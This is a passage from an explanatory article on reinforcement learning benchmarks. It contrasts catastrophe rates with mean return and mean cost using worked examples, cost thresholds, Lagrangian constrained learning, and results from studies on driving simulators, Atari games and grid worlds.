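# Catastrophe rate and average return in reinforcement learning benchmarks

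## What is a catastrophe rate, and why is average return not enough?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. The program's catastrophe rate is the probability that an attempt at the task includes an event the test's designers consider unacceptable, such as a simulated car hitting a pedestrian. Researchers report this rate alongside the average score because a program can have a high average and still fail disastrously in a small share of attempts.

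The program that acts is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is the *environment*. At each time step, the agent observes the current state of the environment, takes an action and receives a *reward*, a number computed from a formula the designer wrote. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, formally a map from each state to a probability distribution over actions. An *episode* is one run of a policy from a starting state to an end or a time limit, such as one trip in a driving benchmark, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards in that episode. Most learning algorithms are designed to maximize expected return. Researchers can't observe this expectation directly, so they estimate it by running the policy many times and taking the mean return, as *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) explains.

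Training also involves chance, because the agent's neural network starts from random values and the agent explores partly at random. A *training seed* is the number that fixes this randomness. Training the same method with ten different seeds produces ten different policies, and some may be much safer than others. In *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) train each method with ten seeds and average the final policy's results over 128 evaluation episodes.

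### The definition

For a given policy in a given environment, the catastrophe rate is

p = Pr(an episode contains a catastrophe).

The true value of p is unknown, so a researcher runs the policy for n episodes, counts the k episodes in which a catastrophe occurs, and reports k/n as an estimate. For example, five such episodes in a hundred give an estimate of 5%.

The idea is older than the current benchmarks. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, define *error states* as dangerous or undesirable states in which the agent's control ends. They define a policy's risk from a given starting state as the probability that the resulting sequence of states ends in an error state. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) puts the same definition in plainer terms, with each episode ending either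 normally or with damage to the agent or something else.

Geibel and Wysotzki also prove that p, the probability that an episode runs into an error state, is itself an average. Suppose that the environment gives a second signal besides the reward, equal to 1 once if the episode runs into an error state and to 0 at every other step. The signal's total over an episode is then either 1 or 0, so the mean of that total over episodes is the probability that it is 1, which is p. Unlike in mean return, a good episode contributes 0 to this average and so can never cancel a bad one.

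### Two policies and their means

Suppose that a designer must choose between two policies. The steady policy returns 10 in every episode. The risky policy returns 12 in 95% of episodes and 0 in the other 5%, and each episode in that 5% ends in catastrophe. Its mean return is

0.95 × 12 + 0.05 × 0 = 11.4.

A ranking by mean return therefore puts the risky policy first, and a reader who sees only the two means, 11.4 and 10, cannot tell that one in twenty of that policy's episodes ends in catastrophe.

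Whether mean return ranks the policies correctly depends on what the catastrophe is. If a delivery robot drops a parcel and the trip earns nothing, the risky policy may well be the better choice, and the ranking is correct. If the robot injures someone, few people would accept the injury in exchange for a higher mean return. The ranking is the same in both cases because the return is 0 in each.

### When the reward understates the harm

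The risky policy has the higher mean return because the designer scored a catastrophic episode at 0. The steady policy would have the higher mean return only if that score were below −28. Designers seldom calculate such thresholds.

Knox and colleagues examined published reward functions for autonomous driving. In nine of them they could calculate the return of two imaginary trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination; in the other, it never leaves its parking place. Seven of the nine reward functions give the crash the higher return. The researchers then asked how often a car would have to crash before staying parked scored as well as driving, and compared the answers with accident figures for human drivers. None of the nine sets a standard as high as the safety record of a legally drunk American driver of 16 or 17. Under even the strictest of them, driving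 still scores as well as staying parked for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as the estimate for those drunk teenagers. (One of the nine tasks was a racing video game, for which real-world standards are out of place.)

There is a practical argument for lenient penalties. An agent that has not yet learned to drive will crash whenever it tries. If the penalty for crashing is very large, the agent may get a higher return by not moving, and so never learn to drive. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen. They answer that the penalty can start low during training and rise to its proper value as the driving improves, while the reward that defines the task stays fixed. That seems right, but the designer must still find the proper value, and the published record suggests that designers find this hard.

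Some harms may have no proper numerical value. Geibel and Wysotzki give the example of a chemical plant that may explode if its temperature or pressure gets too high. The natural return is the plant's yield, but subtracting a penalty for an explosion that could kill people seems inappropriate to them. They also object that, even where such a penalty is acceptable, a large one will make the learned policy generally avoid error states, but the designer still doesn't know how probable an error is. An operator who must keep that probability below some limit needs to know what it is.

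### When the average conceals the distribution

Now let the reward be severe. A third policy, the rare-disaster policy, returns 12 in 99% of episodes and −188 in the remaining 1%, which are catastrophes. Its mean return is

0.99 × 12 + 0.01 × (−188) = 11.88 − 1.88 = 10,

exactly that of the steady policy.

| Policy | Return in each episode | Mean return | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10 always | 10 | 0% |
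| Risky | 12 in 95%, 0 in 5% | 11.4 | 5% |
| Rare-disaster | 12 in 99%, −188 in 1% | 10 | 1% |

Even if the reward function penalizes a catastrophe enough to cancel the gains of many good episodes, a policy that never fails can have the same average return as one that fails badly once in a hundred episodes.

Average return would be enough to compare two policies if the return measured exactly how good or bad each outcome is, with every attitude to risk already built in. Policies with equal means would then be equally good, and p would add nothing to the choice. But the reward functions that Knox and colleagues examined fall far short of this, and a benchmark's many readers may disagree about how bad the same accident is. Reporting p alongside the mean lets them apply their own valuation instead of having to accept the designer's.

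Nor does a measure of spread fill the gap. One might expect a dangerous policy to have widely scattered returns, so that the variance would expose it. Geibel and Wysotzki found otherwise: in their grid-world problem, a policy that heads for the error states as fast as possible has no higher variance than one that heads for the goal as fast as possible. A policy can fail with great regularity. (Measures that look only at the worst returns, such as CVaR, the mean return within a chosen worst fraction of episodes, are a separate matter.)

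In actual benchmarks too, mean return alone can suggest a clear improvement when the catastrophe rate shows no detectable change. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained cars in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with a standard safety-constrained learner and with a version that adds a reward bonus when an image-recognition model matches the scene to descriptions of good driving. They call an episode catastrophic when its recorded unsafe behaviour exceeds four times the permitted budget. On the medium setting, with five seeds and 250 evaluation episodes for each method, the bonus raised mean return from −794 to −543. The catastrophe rate went from 26.0% to 28.0%, but the 95% interval for the change runs from −8.8 to +14.0 percentage points, so the data show no detectable change.

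Mean return and the catastrophe rate are somewhat related, however. On the hard setting both improved, with mean return rising from −653 to −468 and the catastrophe rate falling from 31.6% to 19.4%. On the easy setting both got worse. Mean return may therefore carry some information about catastrophes, but this evidence isn't enough to work out the catastrophe rate from mean return alone.

### Cost as a separate signal

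If harm does not belong in the reward, the benchmark has to record it somewhere else. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, start from the premise that certain errors are unacceptable, for example a robot injuring the people it works with, and Ray and colleagues propose constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way of stating the problem. The environment then issues two numbers at each step: a reward for progress on the task and a *cost* for unsafe behaviour. The learner's aim is

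maximise mean return, subject to mean cost ≤ d,

where the budget d is the highest mean episodic cost that the designer allows. In CRAX an agent incurs cost when it collides with an obstacle, exceeds a speed limit or leaves the permitted region, among other things, and the budget is 25 per episode. Tomilin and colleagues prefer this arrangement to penalties inside the reward because penalties oblige the designer to work out in advance how much performance a given amount of safety is worth. With a constraint, the designer states the limit, and the algorithm looks for the best performance within it.

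Mean cost has the same weakness as mean return. If 99 episodes have no cost and one has a cost of 2,000, the mean is 20 per episode, which is within a budget of 25. A policy can thus satisfy its constraint and still produce a disaster. Geibel and Wysotzki's 0-or-1 signal avoids this problem because each episode counts as either 0 or 1, however harmless or bad it is. This is why Tetteh and Fleming report a catastrophe rate in addition to mean cost.

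Average return still has to be reported alongside the catastrophe rate, because the easiest way for an agent to avoid accidents is to do nothing. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) compares several safe-learning methods by mean return and by mistakes per step. The only method that made fewer mistakes than the paper's own proposal was a risk-averse learner run in two versions, both of which had learned almost never to move.

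### Unacceptable outcomes and poor ones

In ordinary speech, a catastrophe is a very bad result, which would put it at the bottom of the scale of returns. Since 2016, AI safety researchers have also used the word more strictly, for an event so bad that even one occurrence is unacceptable, such as a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. Better driving elsewhere can make up for slow or clumsy driving, but not for hitting a pedestrian.

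On this view, we describe a learner by its probability of catastrophe, p, and the reward it earns when no catastrophe happens. This reward differs slightly from mean return because it excludes catastrophic episodes. For the risky policy it is 12, while the mean return is 11.4. The rare-disaster policy also scores 12, so this view fairly describes the two policies as differing only in p, which is 5% for the risky policy and 1% for the rare-disaster policy.

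The strict notion also involves blame. A judge, who may be a human reviewer, labels an episode catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision in circumstances that its designers could fairly expect it to handle. For Geibel and Wysotzki, reaching an error state is enough. The strict notion also assumes that some policy exists that never causes a catastrophe, whatever the environment does. Critics have called this assumption strong. If the judge looks only at outcomes, and the environment can bring about any outcome regardless of what the agent does, then no policy is safe. Geibel and Wysotzki instead assume that it is generally impossible to avoid error states altogether, so they ask for a policy whose risk stays below a chosen threshold. Their approach therefore requires knowing the size of p, whereas the strict notion treats any value above zero as a failure.

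*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) tests agents on small, unfamiliar grid maps that contain a goal and patches of lava. An agent can fail harmlessly by running out of time, or catastrophically by entering the lava. The paper plots the share of maps solved separately from the share that ended in catastrophe, and finds that agents that missed the goal often ended in the lava. A single success rate would not have distinguished between the two kinds of failure.

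### Catastrophes that the agent forgets

An agent that has lost reward in a catastrophe can later repeat it, as Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) show in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, first posted in 2016. They study deep Q-networks, agents that use a neural network to estimate the future reward of each available action and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. The network learns from a stock of past experience. At first that stock contains many catastrophes, and the agent learns to avoid them. New experience then contains hardly any, and the old examples gradually leave the stock. Further training changes the network's estimates near the danger, with no examples left to correct them, until the agent returns to it. A larger penalty does not help, because it leaves the stock along with the episodes that contained it.

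The simplest demonstration is a game called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill that slopes upward to the right and at each turn steps left or right, with some random slippage. The reward is the player's height, so the highest rewards are next to the edge, but a player who steps over it falls and ends the episode. The simple solution is to move right when below a certain point and left when above it. The deep Q-network finds a good policy quickly, but as training continues, it collapses into a policy that always moves right, and the player falls.

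Lipton and colleagues add a second network that predicts whether a catastrophe is near and has its own permanent store of dangerous states. In Adventure Seeker, agents with this addition stopped falling within 14 runs. In Seaquest, an Atari game in which the researchers counted each lost life as a catastrophe, the addition greatly increased reward but left the catastrophe rate about the same.

*Trial without Error* (2017) reports that catastrophic actions similarly persisted. A human overseer first blocked every catastrophic action; afterwards the agent could act freely but received penalties. It learned to avoid most catastrophes, and its catastrophe rate then seemed to level off slightly above zero. In the game Pong, where blocking remained in force, the agent kept attempting about 0.012 catastrophes per episode. Making its choices deterministic did not stop the attempts. The rate of attempts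 fell only when the researchers stopped the agent from learning by setting its learning rate to zero.

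## What counts as a catastrophe, and when is it counted?

Atari games contain no real catastrophes, because nobody minds if a program loses a life millions of times while it learns to play. *Trial without Error* therefore defined its own. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, which does no harm in ordinary play. In Space Invaders it was shooting one's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it was dying on the first level. The reported 0.012 attempted catastrophes per episode in Pong is therefore the rate at which the agent tried to move its paddle into the forbidden area.

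Two catastrophe rates are comparable only if they measure the same kind of event in the same unit. Published studies differ in the events and units they use, in whether they count catastrophes during training or only afterwards, and in whether they test the agent in the environments it was trained in.

### Events, rulings and thresholds

The simplest definition of a catastrophe is an event that ends the episode. In the grid maps of *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, the episode stops as soon as the agent moves onto the lava. An episode can contain at most one catastrophe, so the fraction of episodes with a catastrophe equals the mean number of catastrophes per episode. The simulator records the event, so nobody has to judge whether it happened.

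*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) defines catastrophic states separately for each task. When the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a catastrophe occurs if the pole falls below the cart or the cart runs off its rail. For a simulated running robot, a catastrophe occurs if the head touches the floor. Catastrophic states don't have to earn a low reward. For example, a designer may count a car putting its wheels on the curb as catastrophic even if this lets the car take a corner faster and collect more reward.

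In what Zhang and colleagues call source environments, where the agent practises, the episode generally continues after a catastrophe. In the target environment, where failure is supposed to be serious, the episode stops at once. A practice episode can therefore contain several catastrophes, while a target episode can contain at most one, even if the agent behaves identically in both. This difference affects a raw count of catastrophes but not the fraction of episodes with at least one.

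A second approach lets a person decide what counts as a catastrophe. *Trial without Error* defines a catastrophic action as one that a human overseer considers unacceptable under any circumstances, including at the start of training. Nobody has to write a formula for a danger that people recognize on sight, but the catastrophe rate then depends on the overseer's judgement. This mattered little in these experiments, because two of the researchers did the overseeing and the rules for each game were simple.

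The researchers also chose only catastrophes that the agent could avoid at the last moment. A Pong paddle can always move up just before it enters the forbidden strip. Losing a point would have been a more natural catastrophe, but the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames before the ball goes past, so an overseer who steps in at the end is too late. This restriction makes sense in a study of blocking, but it means we can learn little from the measured rates about dangers that build up slowly.

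The third approach sets a threshold on total cost. Tetteh and Fleming call an episode a violation if its cost exceeds the budget d, set at 25, and a catastrophe if it exceeds 4d, or 100. They need a rule like this because in MetaDrive neither a collision nor leaving the road ends the episode, so cost can build up for as many as 1,000 steps.

In Bullet Safety-Gym, another simulator they use, a car incurs a cost of 1 for every step in which it touches a puddle or a moving box, and an episode lasts 500 steps. A catastrophe, meaning a cost above 100, therefore requires more than 100 steps of contact, or over a fifth of the episode. Stopping in a puddle and staying there counts as a catastrophe, but hitting a box at full speed and bouncing off does not. The threshold measures how long unsafe behaviour lasts, which is reasonable to measure but isn't what most people would understand by "catastrophe".

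### Moving the threshold

Any threshold on cost is partly arbitrary. As the threshold rises, the catastrophe rate can only fall or stay the same, so a researcher who can choose any threshold can report anything from the fraction of episodes with any cost down to zero. Tetteh and Fleming report the rate at thresholds of both 25 and 100, which shows how much it depends on the choice. The table gives their results for the standard safety-constrained learner. They ran this learner in two configurations on FormulaOne, a simulated racing task.

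| Environment | Cost above 25 | Cost above 100 | Share of violations that are also catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, easy | 18.0% | 14.0% | 78% |
| MetaDrive, medium | 32.8% | 26.0% | 79% |
| MetaDrive, hard | 39.2% | 31.6% | 81% |
| Bullet car task | 20.8% | 13.2% | 63% |
| FormulaOne, first configuration | 14.0% | 2.0% | 14% |
| FormulaOne, second configuration | 29.3% | 22.7% | 77% |

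On MetaDrive, quadrupling the threshold removes only about a fifth of the bad episodes, because most cars that exceed the budget exceed it by a lot. On FormulaOne, the higher threshold removes six-sevenths of the bad episodes for the first configuration but less than a quarter for the second. Therefore, no fixed factor converts a violation rate into a catastrophe rate, even within a single environment.

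The choice of threshold can also reverse a ranking. Another FormulaOne learner, which adjusts its safety penalty with a feedback controller, went over 25 in 15.3% of episodes and over 100 in 8.7%. A version of the standard learner with an image-based reward bonus had rates of 16.0% and 6.0%. The first learner therefore looks slightly safer at the lower threshold but less safe at the higher one. These figures come from only three trained policies for the first learner and two for the second, too few to justify preferring either.

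A benchmark can reduce this problem by reporting the rate at several thresholds. Readers who consider a cost of 30 intolerable, and those who draw the line at 500, can then find a rate close to the one they need.

### Per step, per episode and over a whole training run

The Pong agent in *Trial without Error* attempted about 10⁻⁵ catastrophes per frame, or about 10⁻² per episode. Both rates describe the same behaviour and imply episodes of roughly 1,000 frames. Readers who see only the per-frame rate will probably think the agent much safer than those who see only the per-episode rate.

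If each step carries the same small, independent probability q of a catastrophe, then the probability of at least one in an episode of T steps is

p = 1 − (1 − q)ᵀ,

which is close to qT as long as qT is small. With q = 10⁻⁵ and T = 1,000, p is about 1%. With the same q and episodes of 100,000 steps, p is about 63%. A rate per step therefore means little until we know how long the agent will run.

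The independence assumption is often false. After the agent had mastered Pong, the probability its network assigned to a catastrophic action still varied between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3. Such an agent may be harmless for long periods and then make several attempts close together. Ten attempts in one episode raise the mean number of attempts per episode as much as one attempt in each of ten episodes, but they affect only one episode rather than ten. The mean number per episode is therefore never lower than p, and it may be much higher when catastrophes cluster.

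When a catastrophe ends the episode, rates per step can also make a slower agent look safer. Suppose two agents each enter the lava in 5% of their episodes, but the first agent's episodes last 10 steps on average and the second's last 40. Their rates per step are 0.5% and 0.125%, so the second agent appears four times as safe, although both are equally likely to enter the lava on a trip across the map.

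The rate also depends on whether the agent is still learning, as the full results from Pong show. The researchers tested four combinations. The agent either sampled its actions from its policy or always took the most probable one, and its learning rate was either the usual 10⁻⁴ or zero.

| How the agent chose actions | Learning rate | Attempts per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from its policy | 10⁻⁴ | 0.012 (0.004) |
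| Always the most probable | 10⁻⁴ | 0.079 (0.017) |
| At random from its policy | 0 | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always the most probable | 0 | 0 (0) |

While the agent was still learning, removing the randomness from its choices raised the rate more than sixfold. The researchers attribute the attempts to the kind of forgetting that Lipton and colleagues described. An agent that always takes its most probable action can have a rate of 0.079 or 0, depending on whether its network is still changing. A test of a frozen policy is therefore weak evidence of the same agent's rate if it keeps learning after release.

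All four figures count attempted catastrophes. A program trained to imitate the human overseer blocked every attempt, so no catastrophes happened in Pong. That zero describes the agent together with its blocker, while the 0.012 is the researchers' estimate of the agent's catastrophe rate with the blocker switched off. I would treat the estimate as approximate, since blocking replaces the agent's action with another one and so changes the rest of the game.

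The third unit is the total number of catastrophes during training. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 in each of the three games. This total depends on how long training lasts, and it combines periods in which the agent behaves very differently, so an average rate over all of training would not describe any one period. A new Pong agent, for example, attempted a catastrophe about once every 166 frames, but after 200,000 frames of training it did so about once every 100,000.

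Even so, the total is the right number if training happens in the real world, where each catastrophe does harm whether or not the agent learns from it. The total also shows how many catastrophes remain after a large improvement. In Road Runner, blocking cut deaths fiftyfold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, but at the lower rate an agent still dies 100 times in every million frames.

### Mean cost, cost rate and unbroken runs of danger

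Many benchmarks report cost instead of p. Much of this practice goes back to OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated tasks released with Ray and colleagues' paper. In these tasks, three kinds of robot move through cluttered spaces to reach a goal, press a button or push an object, and a robot incurs a cost each time it does something unsafe, such as running into the clutter (VentureBeat, 2019).

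*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) describes the usual measures. One is the mean episodic cost of the final policy, which most benchmarks report beside its mean return. Ray and colleagues proposed another, the *cost rate*, which is the total cost incurred during training divided by the number of environment steps. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the cost rate is the fraction of training steps that were unsafe.

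The 2024 paper argues that these measures often miss important differences in how an agent explores. It therefore proposes expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), a measure based on the longest run of unsafe steps. A robot that stays in danger for a long time will have a higher EMCC than one that occasionally brushes against an obstacle.

An invented example shows what each measure leaves out. Suppose four policies each run for 100 episodes of 1,000 steps, each unsafe step adds 1 to the episode's cost, and a catastrophe is an episode with a cost above 100. Each policy has 2,000 unsafe steps in total, but they are arranged differently.

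| Policy | Where the unsafe steps fall | Mean cost | Cost per step | p | Longest unsafe run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 20 separate steps in every episode | 20 | 0.02 | 0% | 1 |
| Single lapse | 20 steps in a row in every episode | 20 | 0.02 | 0% | 20 |
| Erratic | 200 separate steps in each of 10 episodes | 20 | 0.02 | 10% | 1 |
| Breakdown | every step of 2 episodes | 20 | 0.02 | 2% | 1,000 |

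All four policies have the same mean cost and cost per step, and all are within a budget of 25. The erratic policy is the worst by catastrophe rate. By longest unsafe run, the erratic and scattered policies tie for best, and the breakdown policy is far worse than any other. Which ranking is right depends on the harm. If the danger is heat building up in a motor, long runs matter, because a brief pause lets the motor cool. If each contact may injure someone, separate contacts are no better than consecutive ones.

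The catastrophe rate also omits much of what happens in an episode. Episodes with costs of 101 and 1,000 count the same, while one with a cost of 99 isn't counted as a catastrophe at all. The rate doesn't show when in an episode the unsafe behavior began, or whether there was one long incident or many short ones. Mean cost includes every unsafe step but mixes bad episodes with harmless ones. The cost rate also mixes early training with late training, so a learner that made all its mistakes in the first tenth of training can have the same cost rate as one that never improved.

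Mean cost places one firm limit on p. If a catastrophe means a cost above 4d, a policy that meets its budget must have a catastrophe rate below 25%. Costs are never negative, so if a quarter of episodes each had a cost above 4d, those episodes alone would push the mean above d. (This is a case of Markov's inequality.) The guarantee is weak, since a car that fails disastrously on one trip in five could satisfy the constraint, and few people would accept such a car.

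Even this guarantee does not hold above the budget. On the medium setting of MetaDrive, one of the policies that Tetteh and Fleming trained had a mean cost of 214 and a catastrophe rate of 26%. Another had a slightly lower mean cost, 204, but a catastrophe rate of 40%. These rates are rough, since each comes from 50 test episodes. But someone who saw only the mean costs would have no reason to suspect that the second policy fails more often.

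### During training or afterwards

Whether a catastrophe during training should count depends on where the agent trains. *Trial without Error* calls an agent safe only if it never takes a catastrophic action while it learns. *Generalizing from a few environments* instead allows catastrophes during training, because the agent trains in a simulator, where it can fall into lava as often as it needs to. Once deployed, the agent has one episode to solve a map it has never seen, and even one step into the lava is unacceptable.

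Zhang and colleagues have the agent practice first in simulation, where catastrophes do no harm, and then keep learning in the target environment, where they are serious. This seems closer to how a company might introduce a robot. It also means that the policy changes from one episode to the next during the test, so a catastrophe rate over the whole test is an average over several policies.

OpenAI designed Safety Gym to compare algorithms by how well they avoid serious mistakes while learning. Ray and colleagues focused on learning because they expected more agents to train directly in the real world, whose complexities, such as dealing with people, are hard to simulate. If they are right, a final policy with p = 0 is not enough to call a method safe, because the method may have caused thousands of accidents during training.

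Measurements taken during training can't replace a test of the finished policy, either. Tetteh and Fleming trained some policies for two million steps on the Bullet car task. At the end of training, the mean cost was 43.0 for the standard learner and 25.6 for the version with the reward bonus. When they tested the finished policies, the means were about 34 and 32, a much smaller difference. The agents chose their actions partly at random in training but not in the test, and the Pong results show how much this can matter.

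### Familiar and unseen environments

A catastrophe rate also depends on how much the test resembles the training. The easiest test reuses the training environments. A harder one uses new environments of the same kind, and the hardest uses environments that differ from anything in training. Zhang and colleagues include this hardest kind of test. In their pole-balancing task, the length setting ranges from 0.4 to 0.8 during training. They then test the agent at 0.6 and at 0.3, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5, the last five of which are outside that range. They also test a running robot with a joint disabled that was never disabled in training.

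It is easy to test agents under familiar conditions by accident. For their MetaDrive tests, Tetteh and Fleming requested scenarios 10,000 to 10,049 from a training pool of 10,000 scenarios. The simulator divides the requested number by the size of the pool and uses the remainder, so a request for scenario 10,000 returns scenario 0. Every test scenario therefore came from the training pool. Nobody recorded which scenarios the agents had met in training, so the true overlap is unknown. The researchers discovered and reported this themselves, and they say their rates apply only to familiar conditions.

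The first environment in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* is a set of 5 × 5 grids, each with an agent, one goal cell and one lava cell. The agent receives +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for reaching the lava. If it reaches neither within 50 steps, the episode ends with a reward of 0. The agent sees the whole map in one version, while in the other it sees only part of it at first and reveals more as it moves.

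The researchers trained deep Q-networks on different numbers of maps, up to 1,000, until performance on those maps stopped improving. They then tested the agents on new maps and averaged the results over nine training seeds.

The separate percentages for solved maps and catastrophes show how often an agent times out harmlessly and how often it steps into the lava, which mean return would have hidden. If s is the fraction of maps solved and c the fraction that end in lava, the mean return is s − c. An agent that solves 80% of maps and enters the lava in the other 20% has a mean return of 0.6, the same as an agent that solves 60%, times out on the rest and never enters the lava.

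Agents that performed perfectly on their training maps still entered the lava on new ones, and the standard agent did so even after training on 1,000 maps. Seeing the whole map helped agents solve more of the new maps but left the catastrophe rate about the same, so making an agent more capable does not necessarily make it safer.

The researchers tried several remedies. One trains nine networks separately and acts on their average estimate of each action's value. Another adds a *blocker*, a classifier that learns from the training record which actions lead straight into lava. If the blocker classifies the agent's chosen action as catastrophic, the agent must try its next choice. If the blocker rejects every action, the episode ends. Most of these methods reduced catastrophes on new maps, including when there were very few training maps.

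With more than 100 training maps, the agent with a blocker had fewer catastrophes than the standard agent but also solved fewer maps. The researchers suggest that the blocker was over-cautious, rejecting too many harmless actions and stopping some episodes that the agent would have completed. Under the paper's definitions, a stopped episode is unsolved but not catastrophic, so stopping these episodes lowers the percentage of maps solved but doesn't affect the catastrophe rate.

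The second environment is CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs to the right to reach a coin. The researchers removed every obstacle except lava. They trained five agents, each with its own seed, on 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels. The coin gives a reward of +5, while both lava and a timeout after 1,000 steps give −5. The mean return is therefore

5s − 5(1 − s) = 10s − 5,

where s is again the fraction of levels solved. The catastrophe rate does not appear in this formula. An agent that solves 80% of levels has a mean return of 3 whether it falls into the lava on all the others or merely runs out of time. Here mean return contains no information about catastrophes beyond what the success rate already gives.

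Agents that played perfectly on a small number of training levels again had catastrophes on new levels. This time, combining the five agents helped slightly with 10 training levels, but overall the combined agents did about as well as a single agent. The researchers used all five seeds to build each combination, so they had only one combination of each kind to test and could not measure how much the result would vary between seeds.

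The results probably differ from those on the grid maps because of timing. On a grid, the fatal action comes exactly one step before the lava, and an agent or a blocker can still correct it. In CoinRun, the agent jumps, cannot change course in the air, and lands in the lava several steps later. The researchers therefore asked whether the agents could recognize the danger in time to call for human help. They ran one episode on each of 1,000 new levels and tried to predict catastrophes from the five agents' estimates of future reward, including how far those estimates disagreed. When the agents had trained on 10 levels, the disagreement improved predictions one step ahead. It was less useful ten steps ahead, when a person would have had more time to act.

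## How can catastrophe rate and average return be combined in one decision?

Choosing a single policy requires a way to weigh mean return against catastrophe rate. A designer can subtract a fixed penalty for each catastrophe, limit the mean cost, limit the probability of a catastrophe, or list the policies worth considering and leave the choice to the user. The steady policy (mean return 10, catastrophe rate 0) and the risky policy (mean return 11.4, catastrophe rate 5%) show how these approaches differ.

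### A fixed penalty

If the designer subtracts a penalty M for each catastrophic episode, a policy's score is

mean return − M × p.

The steady policy scores 10 for any M, and the risky policy scores 11.4 − 0.05M. The scores are equal at M = 28, which lowers the return of a catastrophic episode to the −28 mentioned earlier. A designer who subtracts 20 therefore prefers the risky policy, while one who subtracts 40 prefers the steady policy. A catastrophic episode already loses 12 points of return before the penalty, so at M = 28 it loses a total of 40 points.

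A penalty also limits p, though only loosely. Suppose no policy can earn more than 12 per episode before the penalty. The policy with the best score must do at least as well as the steady policy, so 12 − Mp ≥ 10, and p can be at most 2/M. To guarantee a rate of 1% or less, the designer needs M = 200, about seven times the penalty at which the risky policy loses its lead. The rare-disaster policy is exactly at this limit, since it earns 12 in every episode before the penalty and loses 200 in the 1% that are catastrophic, which gives it the same score as the steady policy.

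In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues tested a learner that subtracts cost from reward. It kept mean cost below the budget of 25 on seven of the eight tasks at the easiest level, three at the middle level and two at the hardest. A likely reason for the decline is that avoiding hazards in a harder task means giving up more reward, so a penalty that was large enough in the easy version becomes too small.

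### A limit on the catastrophe rate

A *chance constraint* sets the highest acceptable probability of a catastrophe, δ, and asks for the highest mean return among policies with p ≤ δ. If δ is 1%, the risky policy fails and the steady policy passes. The designer can do better than the steady policy, however, by choosing between the two at random before each episode. If the risky policy runs in a fraction w of episodes, then

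p = 0.05w and mean return = 10 + 1.4w.

The limit allows w = 0.2, so the risky policy runs in 20% of episodes and the mean return is 10.28.

The extra 0.28 of return comes with an extra 0.01 of p, a ratio of 28. This is also the penalty at which the two policies tie, and the *Lagrangian* shows why. It turns the limit into a charge:

L(w, λ) = 10 + 1.4w − λ(0.05w − 0.01).

Here λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, is never negative. If λ is below 28, L is highest at w = 1, so the risky policy should always run. If λ is above 28, L is highest at w = 0. A mixture can be best only at λ = 28. The multiplier is therefore the return that the designer would gain per additional catastrophe allowed if the limit were relaxed slightly.

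The multiplier depends on the policies available. Suppose engineers improve the risky policy so that its successful episodes return 13. Its mean return rises to 12.35, and the multiplier rises to 2.35/0.05 = 47, although nobody has changed their mind about how bad a catastrophe is. A designer with a fixed penalty of 30 would now switch from the steady policy to the risky one and accept a catastrophe rate of 5%, while one with a 1% limit would still run the risky policy in only 20% of episodes.

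Random mixing may still be unacceptable because the 1% is an average over all episodes, and anyone present in an episode where the risky policy runs faces a 5% risk. If the designer rules out mixing, only the steady policy satisfies the limit.

### How a learner finds the price

In a real benchmark, nobody knows the available policies' returns and costs in advance, so the learner has to adjust λ during training. For a limit d on mean cost, the Lagrangian of a policy π is

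L(π, λ) = mean return − λ(mean cost − d).

The standard safety-constrained learner in Tetteh and Fleming's experiments is PPO-Lagrangian. PPO, or proximal policy optimization, is a common algorithm that improves a neural-network policy in small steps. In each round of training, PPO-Lagrangian runs the current policy for a number of episodes, updates λ, and then changes the policy to earn more reward and less cost, with λ as the weight on cost. In its simplest form, the update is

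new λ = max(0, old λ + η(mean cost − d)),

where η sets the size of the step. The price rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. (Tetteh and Fleming use Adam, an optimizer that rescales each step.)

As an example of the update, suppose each catastrophic episode has a cost of 1 and every other episode has a cost of 0, so the mean cost is p and the 1% limit is d = 0.01. Suppose also that η is 100, λ starts at 0, and the learner is given each policy's p and always runs the policy with the better score at the current λ. While it runs the risky policy, λ rises by 100 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 4 per update and reaches 28 after seven updates. Above 28 the learner runs the steady policy, and λ falls by 1 per update. Four falls cancel one rise, so the learner ends up running the risky policy in 20% of updates, the same share as before.

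If training stops during this cycle, though, the designer may be left with the policy that has a 5% catastrophe rate. Real learners change more gradually, but the problem remains. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) points out that, with neural networks, the Lagrangian method doesn't guarantee that the final policy meets even the limit on mean cost.

The method often works in practice. PPO-Lagrangian met the budget in 23 of CRAX's 24 combinations of task and difficulty, although its rewards were seldom high. The method is also convenient. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) explains that mean cost has the same mathematical form as mean return, so an ordinary learning algorithm can maximize a single signal that combines the two.

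### What a limit on mean cost guarantees

In most benchmarks, cost builds up step by step, and a limit on its mean is much weaker than a limit on p. Markov's inequality, which gave the 25% ceiling on the catastrophe rate of a policy within budget, works for any positive threshold a. If C is the total cost of an episode and its mean is at most d, then

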